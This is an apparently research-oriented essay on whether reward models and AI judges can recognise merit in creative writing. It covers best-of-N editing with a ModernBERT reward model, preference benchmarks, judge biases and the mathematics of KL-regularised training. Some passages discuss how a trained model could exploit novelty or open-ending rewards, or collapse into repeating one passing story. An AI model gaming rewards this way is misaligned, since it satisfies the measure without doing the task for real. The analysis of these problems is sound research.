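A reward model that can't rank two excellent stories may still be able to pick the best of 20 revisions of a weak paragraph. Chakrabarty and colleagues used their ModernBERT reward model to choose among machine-made revisions, and professional writers then judged its choices.

### Find, rewrite, replace

The editing system uses a language model to revise a draft in three steps. The model lists the phrases that need work and gives each one a LAMP category, writes a replacement for each phrase, and swaps in the replacements, leaving the rest of the draft alone. The researchers taught GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to do this by training them on LAMP examples, each of which showed a draft, the phrases marked for repair, the rewrites and the finished paragraph.

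In one example, a paragraph about a couple at an ultrasound scan, an editor marked a sentence in which the narrator squeezes Lila's hand while the technician works, because it lacked detail. The rewrite adds that Lila is lying on a table and that her belly is "rounded". Readers could have guessed both, so another editor might well mark the new sentence as unnecessary exposition, but a model trained on these edits also learns from weak ones like this.

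The editing model writes a different revision each time it runs, so Chakrabarty and colleagues generated 20 revisions of each draft, discarded any that the reward model scored below the draft, and kept the highest scorer. This is best-of-N selection with N = 20. On average, the best of N random candidates falls at the N ÷ (N + 1) quantile of the editing model's output, about the 95th percentile for N = 20, which is the ceiling defined in the introduction. With a perfect reward model, selection would make the editing model's best work its usual work, but it couldn't produce a revision that the editing model would never write.

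### One paragraph at 3.30, 4.43 and 6.84

In one draft, the narrator, a novelist, remembers giving their first novel to their father at 22. The father embraces the narrator and predicts literary greatness. He later dies and leaves a suitcase, and the narrator wins the prize he foresaw. The table compares four details across the first draft, a randomly chosen revision, and the revision the reward model scored highest.

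| Detail | First draft (3.30) | Random edit (4.43) | Selected edit (6.84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The embrace | "an embrace that spoke volumes" | "Afterward, he embraced me" | "Finally, we embraced" |
| The suitcase | "an ordinary object now imbued with significance" | unchanged | "I found significance even in his old suitcase" |
| The keepsakes | "scattered remnants of our shared past" | unchanged | "plenty of other mementos" |
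| The ending | the father's belief is "a compass, gently reminding me" | "I wish I could send him an update" | "I swear I can still hear him now" |

The professional writers ranked the three versions in the same order as the scores. The selected edit is plainly better than the draft. It is about a third shorter and drops the cliché about the embrace speaking volumes. But it also has new flaws. The narrator mentions "how much death loomed over me" before anyone in the paragraph has died, and the father takes in "the feeling of things", which is too vague to picture.

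The revisions left much of the paragraph unchanged. The main events come in the same order in every version, and the narrator always explains what the father's words meant. No version names an object in the suitcase. The paragraph would probably have been better if the narrator had opened the suitcase and found the father's own rejected manuscript. The line with the most personality is arguably the wish to send the father an update, but the reward model did not select the version that contained it.

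### What nine writers preferred

The full trial used 100 drafts, half by GPT-4o and half by Llama, in literary fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. Nine writers recruited through graduate writing programmes ranked the first draft, a random edit and the selected edit. Three of them ranked each set, and their only instruction was to judge overall quality.

The selected edit had a mean rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26, where 1 is best. The random edit was 0.17 of a place better than the draft and the selected edit was 0.68 better, so about three quarters of the improvement came from choosing among revisions rather than from revising. Some of the random edit's gain also came from selection, because the researchers had already thrown out revisions that scored below the draft.

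Writers agreed with the reward model's preference 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when two scores differed by more than one point. The size of the gap mattered a lot:

- When the scores were within half a point of each other, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time.
- When the gap was above three points, the figure was 80%.

The reward model is thus fairly reliable on large differences but little better than chance on small ones. This is a problem when choosing among the best few of 20 revisions, which may well have similar scores. The model could never have agreed perfectly with the writers, though, because they also disagreed with one another.

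The selected edit had the best mean rank in all three kinds of writing and for both models. Its lead was clearer in fiction than in non-fiction, and for GPT-4o than for Llama. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model was trained mostly on fiction and never on text by Llama. The second explanation is puzzling, because Llama wrote 296 of the 1,057 paragraphs in the original LAMP corpus.

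In another test, they applied the human writers' edits to LAMP paragraphs one at a time. Each edit raised the median score by about 0.2, or roughly 1.6 points over the eight or so edits per paragraph, even though the reward model was trained only on paragraphs with all of the edits or none. Its scores evidently respond to small repairs. However, a model that merely detected human editing would produce the same steady rise. The ranking trial avoids this problem because machines wrote every version, but for the same reason it doesn't show how close the selected edits came to a professional's.

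### Finding the flaw was the easy part

The earlier LAMP trial, in which Chakrabarty and colleagues tested a simpler system with no reward model, provides some evidence on that. The writers' edits ranked at about 1.5 and the untouched paragraphs at about 2.5, with the system's edits in between.

In half of the 200 sets, the machine had to find the faulty phrases itself. In the other half, the researchers gave it the phrases a professional had marked, so it only had to rewrite them. Its mean rank was 1.99 in both cases, so its weakness was in writing better replacements.

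The automated editor did well when a passage needed simplifying. For example, it reduced "confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park" to "he remained confused". It did badly when the passage needed a new idea. In one draft, a customer tips "generously but modestly, as if acknowledging a pact of respect". The automated editor changed this to "generously yet with restraint, honoring a mutual respect", which says the same thing in different words. The human editor changed it to "always leaving a 22% tip". That figure makes the customer a particular, slightly fussy man, and an editor could not have found it by following a rule for finding flaws.

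LAMP's only category for missing merits is a lack of detail, and when a model was asked to add detail, it often added ornament. When asked to make a description of a man more specific, it gave him a face like "a topographic map of the city's corruption and neglect". The researchers prompted the models with 25 examples for each category and thought that training on more edits might help. The models are also from 2024, and a current one would probably write better replacements.

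### Better sentences or better ideas?

A reward model trained only on repaired AI paragraphs has a related problem, because its training data includes no prose that was excellent to begin with. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to correct this by adding the 180 human paragraphs described in the last section. They scored paragraphs by award-winning authors at 10 and those by graduate students at 7.5, halfway between 10 and the 5 they took as average.

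They used the retrained model to test whether AI writers lack good ideas or the skill to write them up. For each of 50 paragraphs by award-winning authors, they wrote a short prompt of about 30 words and a long one of 150 to 200. One short prompt describes a family Christmas with a father's new family and a daughter's excuse to stay behind. The long version adds the generous gift of cash, the invitation to Disney World, the false excuse about school, the disappointed half-sisters, and the narrator's suspicion that her father and his partner are relieved. The long prompts were often half to three quarters as long as the paragraph the AI writer had to produce.

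With long prompts, the newest models at the time, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached median scores of about 7.0. No model's median had exceeded 6.6 with short prompts. Graduate students working from the same detailed content as the long prompts had reached 8.6, so that content helped the models but didn't close the gap. The reward model may exaggerate the remaining gap if it simply gives higher scores to human prose. It may also have scored the AI text from long prompts higher because that text resembled a human original.

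If part of the problem is a shortage of ideas, editing phrase by phrase can't do much about it. Chakrabarty and colleagues said that their system reduced the typical faults of AI writing but that the output was "no where near expert quality writing."

### What survives an edit

A further limit doesn't show in 200-word paragraphs, which are too short for much to go wrong with the plot. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) studied stories averaging almost 5,000 words. It took 10,272 human stories from published books and had five AI models write their own versions from the same premises. A language model then answered hundreds of questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time or whether the narrator comments on its theme.

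The answers differed a good deal between AI and human stories. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones, and 79% of AI stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of human ones. A program that used only these kinds of answers, excluding those about style, could tell human stories from AI ones with a score of 93.2 out of 100 on a measure that weights both kinds of story equally.

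Russell and colleagues then edited 278 stories by Gemini, using LAMP's seven categories and examples of professional edits. The program's score on these stories fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. Most of the evidence that Gemini had written the stories remained, even though the categories include unnecessary exposition, and cutting that might be expected to remove many of the explained themes.

This is good evidence that phrase-by-phrase editing doesn't change how a story is constructed. It doesn't show that the construction was bad, since a story can be tidy, chronological and excellent. Gemini also edited its own work, and no reward model chose among several attempts.

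Voice also seems to survive editing, even by a person. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to write personal texts such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. Each wrote two alone and edited four AI drafts to sound like themselves. The researchers measured how similar the texts were in style with a model that places texts by the same author close together.

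On the tasks where people cared most about their own style, editing AI drafts raised the drafts' similarity to the editors' own writing from about 0.51 to 0.56. It lowered their similarity to AI text from 0.73 to 0.69, so the edited drafts were still closer to AI text than to the editors' own writing. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than the editor's own unaided writing. Participants nevertheless thought the edited drafts sounded as much like them as the texts they had written alone.

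In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, people editing AI drafts mostly changed what they knew to look for. They used five times as many contractions as the AI and removed 23% of its em dashes, but they usually left in words such as "guiding" and "exploring", which the AI used far more than they did. The participants were not professional writers, and the researchers acknowledge that two short samples may not capture a person's style.

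One participant added a few lines with a typo and no spaces after two of the commas. These additions raised the similarity to that person's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the errors, the similarity fell to 0.70. This person also left out the spaces when writing alone, so a checker that fixed the punctuation would have removed some of the person's voice along with the flaw.

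### When a small edit changes the story

Local repair can sometimes change what a story is about. In one LAMP paragraph, a character enjoys "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them". The professional editor replaced the unsaid words with a reason for the silence: "She hadn't told them her boyfriend was black." The edit covers only part of one sentence, but it gives the scene a secret, a conflict and a family that the reader may start to distrust. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that about 30% of the writers' edits other than deletions changed the meaning of the phrase they replaced, by a rough automatic measure.

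That edit worked because the editor had an idea for a different story, and the marked phrase only gave them a place to put it. An automatic system could do the same in principle, but a reward model would have to detect that the new idea was worth having. A score that rises by 0.2 for an average repair isn't designed to distinguish a new idea from a tidier sentence.

Some ideas also need changes in several places at once. In one version of Marta's story, she repeats her dead father's line, "It was cold as ice". Adding that line to the end of the dull bakery passage would achieve nothing, because her father has to say it first and the weather has to be hot. An editing model that reads the whole text can make linked changes, as *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes about a system that repairs arguments sentence by sentence.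 The paper accepts that such edits may miss flaws that require reordering a whole argument, though a check found no notable cases. But removing an insult from an argument is a much more local change than adding the father and the hot weather to Marta's story.

Other systems revise more than phrases. *Plug-and-Play Dramaturge* (2025) describes one that revises scripts in two phases. It first reworks the storyline and adjusts the details to match. When this no longer raises the score by at least a set amount, it locks the storyline and concentrates on details such as dialogue and scene descriptions.

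*Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) reports a test of revision guided by criticism of the whole story. Each story had to convey the meaning of a proverb. An AI judge rated the revised stories higher for creativity and slightly lower for fluency. In a small comparison of 40 pairs, people preferred the revised version 65% of the time. A checklist of flaws would have caught the loss of fluency but not the improvement that readers seem to have liked.

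In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), a study of literary translation, however, repeated revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology and did little for the accuracy of the meaning. Language models also don't necessarily add voice when they are free to change more. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares people and language models as editors of human essays. The people made small changes that took the essays in different directions, while the models rewrote much more and moved the essays further from what their authors would have written.

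## Judging between texts that have no obvious flaws

A reward model trained on edits learns from pairs in which one text has flaws that the other lacks. To test whether a judge can recognise merit, researchers need pairs in which neither text has much wrong with it and people still clearly prefer one.

### Pairs with the errors taken out

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and the open-source group M-A-P, describes a collection of such pairs called WritingPreferenceBench. Two creative-writing instructors planned prompts in 51 categories, from fairy tales to product reviews. One prompt asks for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, which she now uses as a cupboard. Twenty language models answered each prompt five times. An automatic screen then removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.

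Eleven trained annotators scored answers from 0 to 3. A 3 is creative and good enough to publish, a 2 is competent but predictable, a 1 is formulaic, and a 0 is unusable. The researchers kept a pair of answers if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least a point, and their lengths were not too different. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

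The table shows how often each kind of judge agreed with the annotators. Random guessing would score 50%. An ordinary reward model scores each text straight away, while the three RM-R1 models write out their reasoning first. The chatbots had no special training for the task and were only told to choose by creativity, style and emotional effect.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward models (average of 4) | 52.3% | 53.1% |
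| Chatbots (average of 14) | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The researchers conclude that ordinary reward models have mostly learned to detect errors, as the asymmetry would lead us to expect. But individual models differ from the averages. One scored 62.6% in English, which is far above chance with 1,200 pairs. Two others, one nearly four times the size of the other, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

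If a fairly small model can pick the more creative of two clean texts 81.8% of the time, machines can check at least some merits. That is harder to reconcile with the claim that excellence can't be checked. But it doesn't show that anyone can list those merits in advance, because the model produces its reasons after reading both texts, as Isenberg's critics do.

The best model reasons before it judges, but so do the other two RM-R1 models, which did much worse. Reasoning didn't help the chatbots either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason first, scored 68.7%. Something else about the best model must matter, perhaps its training data.

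Some of the texts in these pairs also have flaws. The losing texts averaged 1.6 in English and 1.1 in Chinese, and the scoring guide's description of a 1 includes awkward word choice and rigid templates, which an editor would call flaws. The benchmark therefore mostly compares creative writing with competent or formulaic writing, and a judge could do well on it without being able to tell good writing from excellent writing.

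Another worry is that the winning English texts were longer. They averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840, although the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790. A judge that always picked the longer text would make a useful comparison.

*Beyond Correctness* also emphasizes how much the judges' scores varied across genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts. But judging from the percentages, there were only about 25 pairs of poems and 23 pairs of scripts, so large swings are to be expected. The script results are still odd, because 13 of the 14 chatbots scored below 50%, and they seem to share preferences that the annotators don't.

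### Votes on Reddit

*LitBench* takes its human-written stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer a prompt with a story and other users vote for the ones they like. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers used only pairs in which the later story was more popular. They also required at least ten votes per story and a clear difference in votes between the two. The longer story had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length gave no advantage. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

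This filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on about nine times as many pairs, but without the rule about posting times, levelled off at 65% accuracy. One trained on over a million pairs without the length correction reached 70%, but it had a strong bias toward the longer story.

The best reward model in *LitBench* scores each story separately and learns by reducing this loss:

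loss = −ln σ(winner's score − loser's score)

This is the same cross-entropy loss used to train ModernBERT, except that the probability comes from two separate scores. The function σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability, so a story that scores 2 points higher than the other has a 0.88 probability of being preferred.

This model agreed with the voters 78% of the time. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, several other large models reached about 70%, and two small open models scored 58% and 60%. When the researchers trained a reward model to write out its reasons before choosing, accuracy fell to 72%, which is further evidence that reasoning doesn't explain why one RM-R1 model did so well.

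To see what voters rewarded, the researchers read 50 pairs. The winners often had a twist or a good joke. In one, written to a limit of under 50 words, a singer bows to thunderous applause and then pours out the shampoo. The losers were often dry or confusing, but grammatical errors and incoherence generally didn't distinguish them from the winners. The votes therefore reflect merits, at least those that make a text entertaining.

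An automatic analysis found some of the same things. Voters favoured witty or darkly funny dialogue, stories that comment on their own telling, and characters who reflect on their feelings. Sustained first-person narration had the largest weight of any feature, and it counted against a story. First-person narration is neither a merit nor a flaw in itself, but a model trained to win votes might still learn to avoid it, which would rule out stories like *Flowers for Algernon*.

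Votes also depend on things outside the story, such as when it appeared and who wrote it. *LitBench* notes that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, general readers hardly agreed about writing quality (kappa of 0.08), while readers with graduate writing training agreed more (0.41). Vote totals measure average appeal, and only a few readers may love a strange, excellent story.

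The reward model did much worse on stories that weren't from Reddit. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked people to compare the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest. People preferred the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no better than chance at predicting which story people preferred.

It also failed on most of the pairs that Chakrabarty and colleagues used. It scored 50.2% when choosing between a New Yorker author's paragraph and an AI version of it, and 47.8% on the LAMP edits, though it roughly matched the edit-trained model on pairs by skilled human writers. The edit-trained model had failed on the public's votes, so each reward model seems to have learned the taste of the people who supplied its data.

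### Lists, jargon and nonsense

A judge can also respond to features that have little to do with merit. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one of these features. Because rewriting also changes other things, the model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, and the judges compared the two rewritten versions.

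In one example, a plain sentence says that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure, and the version with jargon says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people, four reward models and three chatbots judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature.

The automatic judges disagreed with the majority of people 39.4% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. The chatbots preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models came closest to people on lists, because both like them.

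A preference for vague text is probably the worst of these biases for fiction. A judge with this bias would choose "Marta sold many kinds of bread to all sorts of people" over a sentence about one loaf and one customer, even though LAMP's editors asked for that kind of specific detail. However, the vague answers in this study were about language-technology research, and a judge may treat stories differently.

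Part of the problem comes from the reward models' training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers had a list, people chose the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. The reward models seem to have amplified such patterns. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature was marked as worse. This cut the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The training is useful, but each extra pair teaches the models about a flaw that somebody has already named, so they get better at spotting flaws rather than recognizing merits.

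A model may be even easier to fool when it is asked to judge literary quality. Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, gave OpenAI's GPT models a very plain text about a man walking down a street in the rain, followed by increasingly far-fetched versions of it. According to The News, the models rated the sentences out of 10 for literary quality and consistently gave higher marks to nonsense, even with their reasoning features switched on. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports the same result.

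The wording of the question can matter too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) checked its judges by pairing very short stories with ruined ones, such as the same words in random order or the first sentence alone. In a pilot, asking which text was "better" worked, but asking which was "more creative" failed. A rubric item on creativity could therefore fail even with a judge that can tell an intact story from a ruined one.

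### Full marks for every AI story

GPT-4o's preference for AI paragraphs over those of New Yorker authors does more damage than a bias toward lists if the judge rates all AI text equally, because it then can't help anyone find the best of several AI drafts. The judge in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* scored 100 stories by five AI models and gave every one 5 out of 5 for creativity, originality and value. People gave the same stories an average of 3.27 for creativity, and stories by Reddit users 3.16.

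Its scores varied more for the human stories, but they matched people's scores poorly, with a correlation of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. It mostly gave high creativity scores to the stories it also scored as elaborate.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that they can distinguish between texts that have no obvious flaws, since two judges that gave every text a 5 would agree perfectly. *SAGE* (2026) reports more than 94% agreement between automatic literary evaluations after several rounds of checking, which is impressive, but only as a measure of consistency.

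*Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that post-training made models' own stories more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable prose when they acted as judges. This is encouraging because it suggests that models that write predictable prose won't necessarily favor it when judging.

Many readers also prefer AI text to the work of famous authors. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) cites a study in which people who didn't know the source preferred AI poems to those of acclaimed poets. Readers of a New York Times quiz split evenly between a passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* and a version by Claude Opus 4.5, according to the forum post *Problems with AI prose*. Literary experts tend to favour the human text. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) explains such conflicts by supposing that readers weigh the same features of a text differently. If that's right, a judge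 that prefers the AI version doesn't share the experts' weights but may roughly share the public's.

Some evidence also suggests that a language model can respond to merit in great prose. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) asked DeepSeek R1 to rate 30 texts, from literary classics to anonymous forum posts. The model gave the five literary passages between 8 and 10, but its reasoning showed that it had recognised four of them. The one it hadn't recognised, by James Baldwin, got the 8. Imitations of the five writers on new subjects averaged 7.8 over repeated runs, compared with 9.3 for the originals. The model may have rated the originals higher because they were famous, or because the imitations were worse.

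Moëll then damaged five classic passages in particular ways. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores by only about 0.4 points, while simplifying the structure lowered them by 2.8 and making the voice generic lowered them by 2.3. The generic voice lowered Virginia Woolf's score by 5.7 points but George Orwell's by only 0.4. A generic voice isn't an error, so the judge was responding to a missing merit. The damaged passages were also harder to recognise, so fame could still explain part of the drop. A cleaner test would use excellent unpublished passages.

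### Measuring one merit at a time

Perhaps a judge would do better with a narrower question. Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, a study led from the University of North Carolina, looked at how stories portray their main characters. They adapted eight pairs of opposites from literary theory. A character can be:

- stylised or natural
- coherent or incoherent
- whole or fragmentary
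- literal or symbolic
- complex or simple
- transparent or opaque
- changing or static
- closed or open, depending on whether the ending settles every question about them.

Experts who labelled 100 stories reached a kappa of 0.56, which is moderate agreement and far better than copy-editors managed on whether a text was slop. A language model then labelled the main characters in 200 human stories from Reddit and 4,400 stories by eight AI models that are all small or old by now. Most characters in the AI stories were closed, while most in the human stories were open. The AI characters were also more often stylised, and they changed more often during the story. Larger models wrote much the same kinds of character as smaller ones.

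This is a good way to describe how AI stories differ from human ones, but a story isn't better for having any of these labels. Plenty of excellent stories settle everything. Rewarding open endings would also be easy to exploit. If we cut the last sentence of the dull bakery passage, in which the bread is ready and the customers come in, the ending becomes more open without improving the passage.

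A developer could instead reward a model for matching the mix of endings in human stories. That would be harder to exploit, because the model couldn't score well by always using the same kind of ending. But it might learn to leave the right share of its stories unfinished without learning which stories are better that way.

Novelty seems easier to measure, since a program can count how much of a text already exists elsewhere. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 17 language models on 17 measures of quality, novelty and diversity. The novelty measures often had weak or negative correlations with the others. Hou and colleagues measure quality separately because random words would score very well on novelty and diversity.

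The Creativity Index measures novelty by how little a text overlaps with a large collection of existing text. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* reports a correlation of just 0.07 between this measure and people's creativity ratings. A model trained to raise its Creativity Index score could succeed by writing odd sentences. Adding a quality score would prevent this only if the judge of quality could tell a fresh image from a silly one, and the novelty measure was supposed to avoid the need for that judgment.

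### Predicting which novels readers respect

Critics, prize juries and readers have already judged published novels, so researchers can look for features of the text that correlate with success. *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language* (2017) used vocabulary and sentence structure, among other things, to predict how literary a novel would seem to readers. The full model explained 76.0% of the variation in the ratings. According to *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020), the text alone accounted for 61%.

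These figures are high for a quality that is supposed to resist rules. Literary reputation could still have influenced the ratings, so the 2020 study asked people to rate short fragments without names. The highest-rated fragment came from Mortier's *Godenslaap*, which ranked second of 401 novels in the original survey, but the second-highest came from a novel that ranked 56th. A short fragment evidently shows some of what readers respect in a book, but not all of it.

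A developer using such predictors would have to decide whose respect to aim for. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) compared canonical novels, prize nominees, books by Nobel laureates, bestsellers and novels rated highly on Goodreads, and found a different profile for each group. Canonical novels had the highest perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next word. Bestsellers were more predictable, and the Goodreads novels were too, though to a lesser degree.

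High perplexity would be a bad thing to reward, because shuffling the words of a story raises it. Even among ordinary short stories, people rated those with higher perplexity slightly less effective, with a correlation of −0.23. Canonical novels are presumably hard to predict in ways that are worth the reader's effort, but perplexity can't distinguish those from noise.

More elaborate predictors would take longer to exploit, but they have a similar weakness. They are based on novels whose authors weren't trying to raise the predictor's score, and publishers had already filtered out most of the nonsense. They may fail on the new texts that training produces, as could the rules worked out by Sibley's man without taste, and give high scores to something no publisher would print. It would be safer for a developer to leave such a measure out of the reward and use it as a warning, for example if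 a model's stories became more predictable than any of the published groups.

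## What a rubric reward teaches once every draft passes

A developer who distrusts every measure of merit could reward a model only for avoiding flaws. If the judge never made a mistake, the model's worst writing would improve a lot and its best would hardly change, which is roughly what the asymmetry predicts.

### The base model without its failures

Reward training usually tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL

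KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible result. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one text to another can't raise the total, so the gain from extra probability must be the same for every text. For a text y, that gain is

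reward of y − β × (ln(new probability of y ÷ base probability of y) + 1)

Setting this equal to a constant and solving for the new probability gives

new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(reward of y ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Two texts with the same reward get the same multiplier, so training doesn't change the odds between them. Suppose the base model is 100 times as likely to write the dull bakery passage as the scene in which Marta gives her mother her dead father's answer. If both pass the flaw check, the trained model is still 100 times as likely to write the dull one, whatever β is. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) calls this a known result and measures how real training departs from it.

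Now suppose a text earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to texts that pass. If the quality of the base model's texts is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the best 40% pass, setting β to 1 raises the share of passing texts from 40% to 64%, and setting it to 0.1 raises the share to 99.99%. In the limit, the worst text's quality rises from 0 to 0.6 and the mean from 0.5 to 0.8, while the best text stays at 1.

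The ceiling, which the introduction defined as the 95th percentile, does rise slightly, from 0.95 to 0.98, because the model no longer produces failing texts and each passing text is 2.5 times as likely as before. But the developer could get the same mix of texts without training by generating drafts from the base model and discarding the failures, which would take an average of 2.5 drafts per text. Training is still useful because it avoids generating those extra drafts, but it doesn't teach the model to prefer the best of the drafts that pass.

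The example favors flaw checks because it assumes that the texts without flaws are exactly the best 40%. Dull texts can also pass, which would lower the floor, and good texts can fail, as Marta's scene would under a strict checker. The table shows what happens if the check also rejects some of the texts above 0.9 because they break a rule to good effect.

| | Floor | Mean | Ceiling | Best text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
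| Base model | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Check passes everything above 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Also rejects half of the texts above 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Also rejects four in five of them | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Also rejects all of them | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.9 |

The ceiling falls below its starting level only if the check rejects more than two thirds of the texts above 0.9. That would require a very clumsy check or a model whose best writing nearly always breaks rules. The mean is far above the base model's in every row.

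### Writing the same story forever

Dymetman warns that real training may not reach this filtered version of the base model. A model that repeats one passing text forever gets the same reward as one that writes all of them. The KL penalty favours variety, but it is weak when β is small, and repeating one text is much easier to learn.

Dymetman demonstrates this with texts of three symbols from an alphabet of three. A text passes if its first and last symbols match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible texts. The model could see only the previous symbol when it chose the next one, so it could not match the first and last symbols in general. With β at 0.1, it gave 97% of its probability to a single text. A model that could see both earlier symbols also collapsed when β was small, even though it could have learned the full filtered mix.

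Real language models are far less limited than this toy, so the result shows a risk but doesn't predict what they will do. If a story-writing model did end up always writing the same story, of quality 0.7, its floor and ceiling would both be 0.7, even if the judge had never rejected a good text. The many stories about Elias and his lighthouse look like a mild case of this, though nobody has shown that they have the same cause.

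### Groups with nothing to compare

The formula describes where training would end if it worked perfectly. GRPO compares drafts within a group, so learning can stop simply because they all get the same reward. A draft's effect on the model depends on its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every draft passes, every advantage is zero, and the prompt has no effect on training apart from any pull back towards the base model.

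Even before every draft passes, the model doesn't learn to prefer good drafts to dull ones. If one of four drafts fails and three pass, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The failing draft gets an advantage of −1.73, and each passing draft gets +0.58, whether it is excellent or merely clean.

Learning also slows down well before every draft passes. If each draft has a 90% chance of passing, all 16 drafts in a group will pass about 19% of the time, and at 99% they will all pass about 85% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls groups where every draft passes silent groups. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) drops them and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This reaches the same performance faster, but the model still learns nothing about which passing drafts were better. Comparing each draft's reward with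 a fixed number instead of the group's mean would keep the advantages above zero, but would encourage all passing drafts equally.

A rubric with many criteria loses its effect one criterion at a time. If all four drafts about Marta avoid clichés, each earns the same 2 points for it, and the mean also rises by 2. Making the criterion worth 20 points wouldn't help, because, as *RuACT* (2026) points out, a constant cancels out under any weight. When *RuACT* trained a small model on medical questions, all the drafts passed 36% of the criteria and all failed another 25%, so about 61% of the criteria made no difference between drafts.

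The drafts still differed in quality. In a separate test with the untrained model, a second judge scored how well each draft met the criteria that all of them had passed, and found differences on 71% of those criteria. This judge was also a language model, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the view that the criteria were too coarse.

Equal rewards can also mean that the drafts are nearly the same. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) first tested a method in which one model alternates between learning to answer prompts and learning to write rubrics. Between 27% and 44% of groups still had identical rewards, with the highest share at the last check. The paper's own method therefore measures how much the drafts differ in wording and meaning. When scores are equal, it uses the group to improve the rubric writer if the drafts differ,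 and skips the group if they are nearly identical, since a rubric could do little to distinguish them.

Something similar happens with stories. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a fixed rubric leveled off within a few hundred steps.

### Mistakes about the best drafts cost the most

Ties among good drafts waste an opportunity, but ranking those drafts in the wrong order does more harm. Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem in *Chasing the Tail* about how much more. They assume that the true quality of the base model's answers to a prompt is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward is a function f of true quality, and it may scramble the order, but the rewards must also be spread evenly from 0 to 1. This rules out ties, so the theorem doesn't cover a pass/fail check. Under these assumptions:

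- The KL divergence between the trained model and the base model depends on β but not on f. A bad judge moves the model just as far as a good one.
- The trained model's average quality is ∫ f⁻¹(u) exp(u/β) du ÷ (β(exp(1/β) − 1)), with the integral running from 0 to 1.

Here u is a reward, and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the text that received it. The factor exp(u/β) grows so quickly with u that the texts the judge scores highest dominate the average.

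Comparing two judges shows the size of the effect. One ranks every text correctly except the best tenth, which it puts in reverse order. The other reverses only the worst tenth. Quality in this table runs from 0 to 100.

| β | Average quality with a perfect judge | Points lost by reversing the best tenth | Points lost by reversing the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 90.0 | 1.04 | 0.00013 |

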